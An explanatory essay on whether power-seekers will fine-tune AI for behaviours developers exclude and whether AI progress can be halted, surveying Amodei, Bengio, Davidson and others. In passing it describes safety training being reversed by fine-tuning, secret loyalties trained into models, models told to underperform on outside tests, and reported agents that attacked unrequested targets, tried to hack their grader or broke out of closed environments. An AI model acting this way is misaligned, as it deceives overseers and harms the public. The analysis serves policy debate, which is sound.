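# Whether people seeking power will train AI on behaviours others exclude, and whether AI progress can be halted

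## The two claims, and how an AI system gets its behaviour

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) try to keep certain behaviours out of their systems, such as deceiving users, helping to make weapons or helping someone seize power illegally. Some researchers, politicians and company employees also want AI development itself to slow down or stop. People who doubt that either kind of restraint will do much good tend to give two reasons. One is that criminals, companies, rulers or insiders who want power will train AI systems on the behaviours that careful developers leave out. The other is that nobody can stop AI development.

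Both ideas appear in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote at length about how governments and companies might use AI to take or keep power. He also argued that stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, was untenable because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, other companies would soon build whatever one company declined to build, and authoritarian states would carry on while democracies paused. Amodei was arguing for caution, so these views are not held only by people who want AI to progress faster.

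Put that briefly, each claim hides several steps, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. Call the first the training claim:

1. Some people and organisations want power, and an AI system with excluded behaviours would help them get it.
2. Some of them can obtain a capable model, along with the data, hardware and skill to train it.
3. Training can give a model a behaviour that careful developers exclude.
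4. The resulting model is strong enough for the behaviour to matter.
5. So excluded behaviours will appear in AI systems that matter, whatever careful developers do.

The second is the inevitability claim:

6. Advanced AI promises so much money and military strength that many companies and states want to build it.
7. Any one of them that stops alone loses ground to the others, so none will stop alone.
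8. They will not stop together either, because nobody could check or enforce an agreement among them.
9. Even if a halt did begin, it would break down as chips and know-how spread.
10. So AI development cannot be halted.

Neither conclusion means that restraint is pointless. That would also require the premise, rarely stated, that restraint achieves nothing unless it binds everyone and lasts for ever. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts suspected that many people who worry about AI see no value in a delay that can't be permanent or a regulation that would miss some dangerous projects. She called this a bad mental habit, but allowed that her diagnosis might be unfair.

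### How a model acquires behaviour

Whether someone can put an excluded behaviour back depends on how the developer left it out. A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. The model produces an output, and a training algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides model development into stages, and developers can exclude a behaviour in different ways at different stages.

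Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This calculation is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the review's estimate, including data and specialist labour.

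A model trained on text from the internet learns from a great deal of material about lying, fraud and explosives. Developers can remove some of that material before training, which is called data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without certain biology texts resisted long attempts to retrain them. Filtering should work best for knowledge contained in identifiable documents. Deception is harder to filter because it appears throughout novels, court reports and history books, and a model that had learned nothing about it would understand them poorly. Someone who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

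After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, adjusting it with a much smaller set of examples or rewards. In fine-tuning by example, they show the model the answers they want, including polite refusals to help with a weapon. In fine-tuning by reward, or reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do much of their work on a model's behaviour during fine-tuning. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models at this stage to follow a written document of values and principles, as Amodei explains.

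That work is also easiest to undo at this stage. The algorithm works the same way whatever behaviour is rewarded, so the procedure that taught a model to refuse can teach it to comply, and fine-tuning needs far less compute than pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users can fine-tune a model for harmful purposes or reverse its earlier safety training.

Developers add the final safeguards at deployment, when the model goes into use. Filters scan what users type and what the model produces, and staff or software watch for misuse. These safeguards can be costly. Amodei puts Anthropic's filters against biological weapons at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. Because any one safeguard can fail, developers now combine them across training, deployment and later monitoring, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report*'s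 second update of 2025 calls defence-in-depth. But a deployment filter does not change the model's weights, so the model may still be able to do what the filter blocks, and a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter off.

So control over a model's behaviour depends largely on who holds its weights. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers, and the company can refuse them or shut an account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, but through the company's own service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Releasing the weights benefits researchers, who can examine the model, and smaller groups, who can adapt it to, say, a minority language. But a release can't be undone, because websites that take a model down can't delete the copies people have already made.

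Closed weights can also leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but said it was doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Insiders don't need to steal the weights because they already work with them.

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the same review, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it helps people catch up but cannot by itself advance the state of the art.

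### What "someone will train it" can mean

The weakest version of the training claim is that someone seeking power will try to train AI on behaviours others exclude. This is hard to doubt, because it requires only a motive and some access. It also proves little, since attempts can fail.

A stronger version of the claim is that someone will succeed with a weak model, meaning one that trails the frontier (the highest level of general capability that any model has reached). This is quite plausible because the expensive part of training an open-weight model is done before its release, so whoever downloads it pays only for fine-tuning. How weak such a model is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and that gap changes over time.

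The strongest version of the claim is that someone will succeed with a frontier model, which is much harder. The person must pay to train a leading model from scratch, steal one, or already have authority over a developer that owns one. Few criminals could do any of these, but a government or the leadership of an AI company might. Evidence that hobbyists can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model is therefore very weak support for this version, although people often cite it.

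Which version matters depends on the harm. For seizing power, a model's strength relative to everyone else's is probably what counts. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter AI-driven drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. If so, a would-be ruler with a weaker model faces opponents with better ones. Biological weapons are different because a pathogen spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatments have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. A model that could coach a novice through making such a weapon would be dangerous however far behind the frontier it was.

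### Halting, pacing and restricting

"Stopping AI" can also mean different things. A halt means stopping development beyond some level of capability, for a fixed time or indefinitely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Their draft would stop dangerous advances in capability until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Even this strict proposal would let people keep using the safe AI applications they already have.

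Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities while development continues. Amodei proposed it in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to choosing not to bolt a rocket engine to the back of the car, in a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

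Restricting particular actors or uses does not change the overall pace of AI progress. US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China restrict an actor, since Chinese developers get less compute while American developers continue as before. A ban on governments using AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens, which Amodei would apply even to democracies, restricts a use.

An argument against one of these measures may not apply to the others, and Amodei's own writing shows how easily they get confused. In January he called even substantial slowing untenable, but by September he was asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from November, he still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues there that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe AI is possible. Those are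 reasons not to want a halt, but they don't show that a halt is impossible, which is what the inevitability claim asserts. His arguments for that claim, about rivals and enforcement, are in the January essay.

### What "it cannot be halted" can mean

If the phrase means that a halt is physically impossible, it is wrong, at least for now, because frontier training runs on vast numbers of chips in data centres that people can switch off. Some writers do talk as if AI progress had a will of its own. The manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favour of faster technical progress, describes an engine that cannot be stopped. Most people who call AI unstoppable are making a weaker claim.

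Usually they mean that no one will choose to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among the people building AI that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. This supports step 7, that nobody will stop alone, but not step 8, that they won't stop together, because an agreement that each party could check would change what each stands to lose. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies seem to have reasoned this way in July 2026, when they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, should that ever become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,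 2026).

People may also mean that no halt would last, which has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that distillation and methods for spreading a training run over many sites have made many AI projects less dependent on large central computing facilities. If that continues, a halt would be harder to police. But how long a halt must last depends on its purpose. Two years would be too short for a ban meant to be permanent, but may be enough for a delay meant to give safety research time to catch up. Amodei's September essay estimates that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

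### Why the claims are independent

If governments halted frontier development tomorrow, anyone with suitable hardware could still fine-tune the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The inevitability claim would then be false, but the training claim would still be true of models at that level. The halt would still matter, because nobody could corrupt a model stronger than those that already existed.

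Even if no one ever trained a model maliciously, companies might still race each other for customers, and states for security, so development could be just as hard to stop. Models trained with good intentions could also behave badly. Amodei describes a 2026 incident, involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that was grading their work.

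In practice, the inevitability claim affects the training claim more than the reverse. If development continues, abilities that only frontier models have today will probably appear later in models that anyone can download, and people who can corrupt only weak models now will have stronger ones to work with. The inevitability claim, if true, therefore makes the training claim more worrying each year. The existence of people who would misuse AI does not settle whether a halt is possible. It is a reason to want a halt, which would limit the strength of the models those people could get, but also a reason for careful developers not to stop on their own and leave the frontier to them.

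## The view that people seeking power will train what others exclude

Careful developers exclude certain behaviours because they would be useful to people who would misuse them. A fraudster wants a model that lies well and never drops the pretence. A terrorist wants patient, expert help with a weapon, and a ruler facing protests wants machines that obey every order. So some people who want power have a reason to train models on the behaviours others exclude, and that reason grows stronger as models improve.

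One developer's restraint doesn't remove that reason. Amodei wrote in January 2026, for example, that some of Anthropic's competitors also filter out help with biological weapons, but others don't. At the time, nothing required companies to keep their filters, and a company could save money by dropping them.

The number of capable actors also matters, because only one has to defect. Suppose, for illustration, that each actor able to build a dangerous model has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With a hundred such actors, the chance that at least one does it is about 63% a year. With five, it is about 5% a year, or roughly 40% over a decade. Nobody knows the real figures, but "someone will do it" is much more likely to be true of things thousands of people can do than of things only a handful can.

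### Criminals and terrorists

Most criminals want money, so they need a model that can impersonate people, write convincing lies and find weaknesses in software. They can often get one cheaply. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, existing models are already good enough to mount sophisticated cyberattacks and produce convincing fakes, and a skilled user who runs into a company's safeguards can switch to an open model.

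Terrorists need a model that can and will teach them how to make a weapon. Amodei observes that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but even it could not make a contagious weapon. An AI that coached an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months would give the ability to people who had only the motive.

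The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people may not do the terrible things they could. A biological attack might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people, and most disturbed loners wouldn't manage the months of careful work it takes. He grants all this, and would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible. But he calls these deterrents flimsy protection, because the motive has to appear only once among millions of people over several years, and organised terrorists have shown plenty of patience. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that the damage from such attacks varies enormously, so a long period without one is little comfort, because the first successful attack could cause a pandemic.

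In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio considers someone who builds a hostile AI on purpose. By a rogue AI he means an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. He argues that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle learn as well as a person. A computer that did so would soon surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read most of the internet. People already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and the training method doesn't guarantee that those goals include human welfare. He concludes that once people know how to build such a machine, somebody could build a rogue AI.

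Bengio accepts that "could" doesn't mean "will", but he argues that some people would choose to cause harm. Hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults and psychotic episodes already lead to violence, and the damage is limited because the people who commit it are fairly rare and have only modest means. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, and each one destroys a city or a region. Building a dangerous AI from a public recipe on affordable hardware would take far less. The attacker might not even have to train a model, since giving an open model a goal in plain language could be enough.

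Bengio wrote in 2023 that no existing AI was powerful enough for the scenario he described. It could happen only if very capable models first became cheap or public, which depends on which models developers release and how well they protect the rest.

### Companies and their regulators

Companies seek profit, and the behaviours they might want are subtler than weapons advice. They might want a sales agent that manipulates, a companion that makes its users dependent, or a system with more freedom to act than is safe. They have the staff, data and money to fine-tune for any of these, although few can train a frontier model. They may also cause harm unintentionally. Bengio expects that companies competing for market share, and militaries preparing for cyberwar, may find that their systems perform better with more autonomy, and so end up with AI that pursues its goals in ways nobody intended.

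The philosopher Forrest Landry argues in his notes *Institutions cannot restrain dark triad AI exploitation* that laws will fail to stop companies from profiting by harm. (The "dark triad" is a psychologists' label for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.) He expects the harm people are most likely to notice to come from criminals, predatory businesses, cult leaders and self-serving politicians, who will use AI to set better traps and to extract money from more victims, faster and less visibly. He thinks the public worries about the wrong things, such as surveillance and fake content. In his account, psychopaths do especially well because a tool with no feelings suits a user who has none for others, and their rivals must then adopt the same tools to keep up.

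According to Landry, regulators understand the technology less well than the industry does and have too many complicated problems to attend to at once. They face well-funded lobbyists who use AI themselves and who sway policymakers or, in some cases, become policymakers. He concludes that no present form of government can protect people from predatory uses of AI, and that without something better the result is eventual collapse.

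The part about lobbying and overload is believable, because regulators of other complex industries have the same trouble. Landry gives almost no evidence for the rest, though. He mentions growing bank fraud and market manipulation without figures, and appeals to "nearly all historical precedent" without naming a case. He also assumes that AI helps only the people who cheat, when tax inspectors and fraud investigators can use it too. Most of what he describes is misuse of ordinary models, which requires no special training. His worry is therefore broader than the training claim and supports it only indirectly. If governments can't stop people from using AI to cheat, they probably can't stop them from training it to cheat better.

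### Governments

Rulers want to stay in power, and states want an advantage over other states. The tools that worry Amodei most are fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy. A repressive government would want unconditional obedience from all of them. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and many people will refuse some orders. A government can also afford far more than a criminal, and may be able to compel a company to cooperate.

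Amodei ranked the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression. City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?* gives the order:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which in his view has the clearest path to an AI-enabled totalitarian state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, which could turn the technology on their own citizens.
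3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres.
4. AI companies.

He admits that the last entry was awkward for a chief executive to write. AI companies have the data centres, the frontier models and the most expertise, and some of them talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes, he says they could use their products to "brainwash" those users.

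Critics dispute the order of Amodei's list. Mowshowitz finds it curious that AI companies come last, and thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to ranking China first, arguing that authoritarian rule at home doesn't make a country a threat abroad, and points out that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most. The objection has some merit, because the list mixes repression and conquest, which could come from different governments.

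For the training claim, who is on the list matters more than the order. Amodei's own company belongs to the fourth group, so the list does not neatly separate careful developers from power-seekers.

### Insiders and the AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest argument about insiders, who already have access to a frontier model. They assume AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, which was well beyond what existed when they wrote.

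The argument begins with the fact that nobody rules alone. A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

AI could do the work of those people. To show the possible scale, the three authors divide an estimate of the largest AI company's computing power by 2030, about 10²³ FLOP per second, by estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion digital workers.

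Those workers have to answer to someone. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI follow his orders would seem proper. It is also hard to write a rule for what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and few people would wait for one during a war. The result could be AI systems that obey one person, which Davidson and his co-authors call singular loyalty. That person wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

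A secret loyalty is more troubling than an open one, because other people can see an open loyalty and object to it. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with AI systems that take his orders. He tells them to train the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve everyone, and no other human has to know. That generation trains the one after it in the same way, and the army eventually buys one of the later systems. The army's inspectors find nothing, because their own AI is weaker or they never see the training data.

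Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to train a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work still took many people. Researchers have since built small-scale versions for study, beginning with the test models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Models may also favour a boss somewhat without being trained to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports that models lean towards a chief executive's private interests when told they answer to that person.

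*AI-Enabled Coups* lists exclusive access as its third danger. Rising costs, AI-run research and government mergers could leave only one or two leading projects, and within each project the most dangerous abilities might be open to only a few executives or officials. These few people could break into an army's machines, or secretly have robots build them an army. They could also stay within the law for a long time, using superior strategy and propaganda to win elections and then weaken the courts. They could hide their advantage by telling the model to do badly on outside tests.

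The argument is strong on means and opportunity, but Davidson and his co-authors deliberately say little about motive. They make no claim about how many people would try to seize power. They think the most likely plotter starts with modest aims, and they mention that someone might seize power because they sincerely believed the alternative was catastrophe. They also count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so the wish to seize power can't be very rare, although we can infer little from that history about the executives and officials who will control frontier AI.

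By June 2026 Amodei was making a similar case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which warned of a "surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". His example was a drone army obeying unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

### Capability and defence

If the danger of a harmful model depends on its strength relative to other models, defenders can counter it with stronger ones. Developers with more money and chips can build better models, which defenders can use to patch software, spot fraud and trace attackers. Amodei has some hope that defence can keep up with attack in cybersecurity, given enough investment. If it can, criminals with corrupted open models can still cause trouble, sometimes serious, but they can't contend for power.

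Stronger AI helps much less against pathogens, and some of the best defences don't involve AI. Companies that make DNA to order could check orders for dangerous viruses, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports making such checks compulsory, alongside safeguards on the models.

The defence reply is weakest against governments and insiders, because it assumes that the defenders have the better model. A plotter who runs the leading AI project would have that model instead. The lead may also grow, since each generation of AI can help to design the next. A stable balance between several powers would protect them from one another, but Amodei points out that each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with.

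### Whether the plotter can trust the machine

People who want power also need AI systems that won't turn on them. A would-be dictator wants a model that deceives his opponents but is honest with him, and that follows his orders even when they are illegal but ignores everyone else's. Training this selective loyalty is harder and requires more precision than training a model to stop refusing requests.

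Someone who trains AI to help him seize power may lose everything if he gets the training wrong. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took over.

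That should deter a cautious plotter who understands the problem, but not one who wrongly believes he has solved it, and his mistake would leave everyone else worse off. It also does little to deter ordinary crime, because a fraudster can tolerate a model that fails one time in ten.

### Resignation or tighter control

A careful developer has nothing to gain by training its own models to deceive people just because a criminal might, so restraint isn't futile. None of the writers who make the case in detail recommends giving up. Bengio wants massive investment in research and in national and international policy. Landry, the gloomiest, calls for new forms of government that psychopaths can't capture, though he doesn't describe one. Amodei wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, strong protection for their weights and a government power to block unsafe models. He and Anthropic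 would also deny advanced chips to China, and Anthropic warns that the best models could otherwise "enable automated repression at scale".

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups or with inserting secret loyalties, having outsiders audit the systems, and making armies buy from several suppliers. A determined leader could remove some of these obstacles. But Davidson and colleagues suspect many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, and in that case removing the easy chances would prevent most attempts. They also note that leaders who don't know which of them will become the most powerful all have a reason to agree on such rules now.

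Restricting access can't recall models that people have already downloaded, so Educated Guesswork recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse instead of trying to prevent it at the source. The remedies also conflict. Keeping terrorists and foreign spies away from a powerful model means giving few people access, which makes a coup easier. Davidson and his co-authors would share powerful abilities among company staff, auditors and several branches of government, and would avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers made one necessary. How widely to share depends on whether outsiders or insiders are the greater threat, and people who accept every step of the argument can still disagree about that.

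## The view that AI development cannot be stopped

If anyone who controls a powerful model might corrupt it, an obvious remedy is to stop building more powerful ones. A common objection is that nobody can stop AI development. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) and argues against it.

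People agree with Altman for different reasons. Some think physics or economics determines the path of technology. Others think AI is too valuable to give up, or that a company or country that stopped would only leave the work to a rival. Each reason needs its own evidence, and some support only a weaker conclusion than "AI cannot be stopped".

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism here means the belief that human choices can hardly alter the course of technology. The boldest version comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose manifesto describes an unstoppable engine. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explain the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. According to the podcast Bankless, "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic.

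Jezos and bayeslord start from the idea in physics that matter that takes in energy from its surroundings tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things do this well, and they make copies of themselves. Intelligence speeds up the process because an intelligent creature can spot patterns that lead it to new resources. Jezos and bayeslord treat companies and states as larger organisms that compete in the same way, so that over time the more intelligent ones win. They call this tendency the "will of the universe".

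They also argue that governments can't steer the process, because an economy is a chaotic system, officials see only part of it, and any model simple enough for a person to understand will leave out too much. They add that regulation makes companies more alike, while adaptation needs variety. For this they draw on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members.

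Even if the physics is right, no one can use a tendency that operates over the history of the universe to predict whether people will build a particular machine this decade. Neither a civilisation that stopped building AI nor one that AI destroyed would break a law of thermodynamics. The argument about governments is better, but it shows only that regulators will steer badly, and closing a data centre requires much less understanding than steering an economy. Jezos and bayeslord complain that over-regulation "slows down progress", so they must think that people can slow it. They also expect adaptive systems to win only on "sufficiently long timescales", so it is hard to see what length of delay would prove them wrong.

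Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. They say machines that replace workers entirely will "inevitably be created" because they will be much more useful than tools that assist workers. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

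Simultaneous inventions give this view some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. But a country, or all countries together, might still have been able to keep telephones out.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", defends a different kind of determinism, which holds that a society's way of producing things does much to shape its character. Growing rice, for instance, takes irrigation, which somebody has to fund and control. A person could accept this and still think a society can refuse a technology, perhaps because it foresees how the technology would change it.

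Other critics dispute the claim that nobody chooses how technology develops. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others. Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, concedes that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but thinks it is becoming more coordinated. He also thinks a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to pursue.

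Economic determinism can be tested, unlike the e/acc argument. It would be hard to defend if competing countries all left a valuable technology alone for decades. In *We can prevent progress* (2026), Katja Grace suggests human genetic modification as a possible example. It could make a country more competitive, but to her knowledge hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement not to. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini regard prominent disputes about AI's future as mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, which facts about the machines won't settle. That seems right about the "will of the universe", but less so about arguments based on money and rivalry, because people can check at least some of their premises.

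### The argument from usefulness

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. According to Lovely, perhaps the most common argument that it is inevitable is that it is too useful not to build. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that AI companies have hundreds of billions of dollars of investment at stake. Few governments turn down economic growth. Fossil fuels show how strong such incentives can be. After decades of warnings from scientists, they still provide 82% of the world's energy, by Lovely's figure.

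Lovely thinks that AGI should be easier to restrain than fossil fuels, because the world already depends on coal and oil but not on AGI, which doesn't exist yet. He also points out that governments care about employment and social stability as well as growth, so their interests may differ from those of the AI companies they regulate. His first point will weaken as businesses reorganise around AI and come to expect the next model.

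A technology's usefulness doesn't drive its development until somebody believes in it and funds the work. Lovely notes that computers powerful enough to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but nobody knew it was worth doing.

Grace argued in her 2022 essay that if a superintelligence would probably destroy the world, it is worthless to its makers, and they have no economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because the rewards come years before the damage. So the argument from usefulness works only if advanced AI will be safe enough to be worth having, or if its builders will wrongly think so.

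A commenter on Grace's 2026 essay argued that AI might be harder to stop than the technologies she lists, for three reasons. First, the danger carries little political weight, scientists don't agree on it, and nobody can point to a concrete case that would convince an outsider. Second, stopping would have large economic costs. Third, countries around the world would have to coordinate quickly. The commenter said that none of Grace's examples combines all three difficulties.

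A reply in the same discussion distinguished losing future gains from damaging the existing economy, and noted that nobody proposes to take away today's language models. Keeping those models would make stopping less costly, though investors who have paid for data centres in the hope of better models would still lose a lot. Concrete cases have also become easier to find. Geo News reported that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents in which AI systems broke out of closed environments and attacked websites.

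The argument would be much weaker if a large economy gave up a profitable kind of AI and kept to that decision while others made money from it.

### Someone else will build it

A company that accepts the danger may still go ahead because it expects that a less careful rival will if it doesn't. Lovely says people in AI labs reason this way, and Barnett and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they describe holding back as waiting for others to go ahead.

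This view may be correct as advice to one company. If the leading developer is four months ahead and stops, the next one reaches the same point about four months later, or somewhat later if it was learning from the leader. But a government with authority over all the companies could change what each expects the others to do. The argument therefore shows only that no company will stop alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

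How far this view applies depends on how many organisations could do the work and whether anyone could stop them all. Lovely quotes a technology entrepreneur who said that regulating AI development was impossible "unless you control every line of written code". Lovely replies that this might be true if people could build AGI on a laptop, but that a few companies dominate the supply of the chips that advanced models need. Developers can also be wrong about their rivals. He notes that the United States built the atomic bomb in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead.

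### China and the Trump administration

In the national version of the argument, the rival is China. Grace was already answering this version in 2022, and it came up again in September 2026, after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him. Geo News reported the reaction in Washington. President Donald Trump dismissed the industry leaders' warnings as "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, explained Republican reluctance to regulate by saying that regulation could stifle innovation and let China win the AI race. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump who is still influential at the White House, said, "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic," and argued that AI companies faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

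None of these remarks amounts to a claim that AI can't be stopped. Trump was rejecting the warnings themselves. Sacks may be right about motives, but a company that wants a slowdown for selfish reasons can still carry one out. If fear of lawsuits makes companies want to slow down, liability law is one way to slow them. Johnson's worry also rests on the assumption that regulation would hold back American AI.

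The administration's position is still a serious practical obstacle. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agree with Amodei that rules set by the industry would not be enough, so they need a government willing to act. But this is one administration's position, and an election or a bad enough accident could change it.

The argument about China also assumes that Chinese developers would continue while American ones stopped, that they are close enough to overtake them during the halt, and that the Chinese government would refuse a joint agreement. The evidence on whether it would refuse was mixed in September 2026. Several media outlets said that China was wary of any American attempt to impose rules, but the United States planned to discuss AI safety during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month.

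The gap between the two countries may also depend on what American companies do. Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American models would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. The argument that AI development cannot be stopped therefore depends partly on whether Chinese developers could keep advancing AI without American chips and models. Anyone who supports export controls to keep China behind already believes that other countries can slow a determined state's AI development.

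### The presumption against blocking technology

Many people who think AI development cannot be stopped also think stopping it would be wrong. They want a very strong reason before blocking any new technology, because technology has made people richer and healthier for centuries, often over the objections of those who feared it. Some people who favour slowing AI share this presumption. They worry that popular complaints about AI, such as lost jobs and disinformation, would have justified blocking many technologies that turned out well.

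Barnett, writing on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), goes further and compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Most other technologies came to depend on electricity. He cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises the rate of economic growth at least tenfold. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. At 30% it would double in under three years, and by the end of a two-year delay it would be more than a third smaller than it could have been.

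Those numbers assume that AI can do almost all human work. People who want a halt are most afraid of losing control of AI that capable, so the size of the benefit can't settle whether a halt is worthwhile without an estimate of the risk. The answer also depends on how much of the benefit requires AGI. Lovely argues that a halt to AGI could leave people free to develop specialised AI for medicine or the climate, while Barnett and his co-founders believe that such tools can never be as useful as full automation.

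Delay can cause deaths as well as financial losses. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* quotes an estimate that the ethics boards which approve American medical research save a handful of people a year and cause between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths by delaying better treatments. Law & Liberty's *The Promise of AI* argues that even a six-month pause in AI could harm society, and cites the Ottoman Empire's late adoption of a new technology as a warning. One commenter on Grace's essay strongly suspected that government red tape might slow safety research even more than it slowed AI itself.

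These are good reasons to be careful about a halt, but they undermine the claim that one is impossible. Ethics boards can't have caused thousands of deaths unless they delayed treatments. *The Enemies of Progress*, which defends new technology, blames regulation for the stagnation of nuclear power, drug discovery and high-speed transport. According to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while enthusiasts for progress see it as fragile and in need of constant protection. Someone who thinks technology needs protection from regulators can't easily also think that regulators are powerless against it.

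### What "progress" means, and who believes in it

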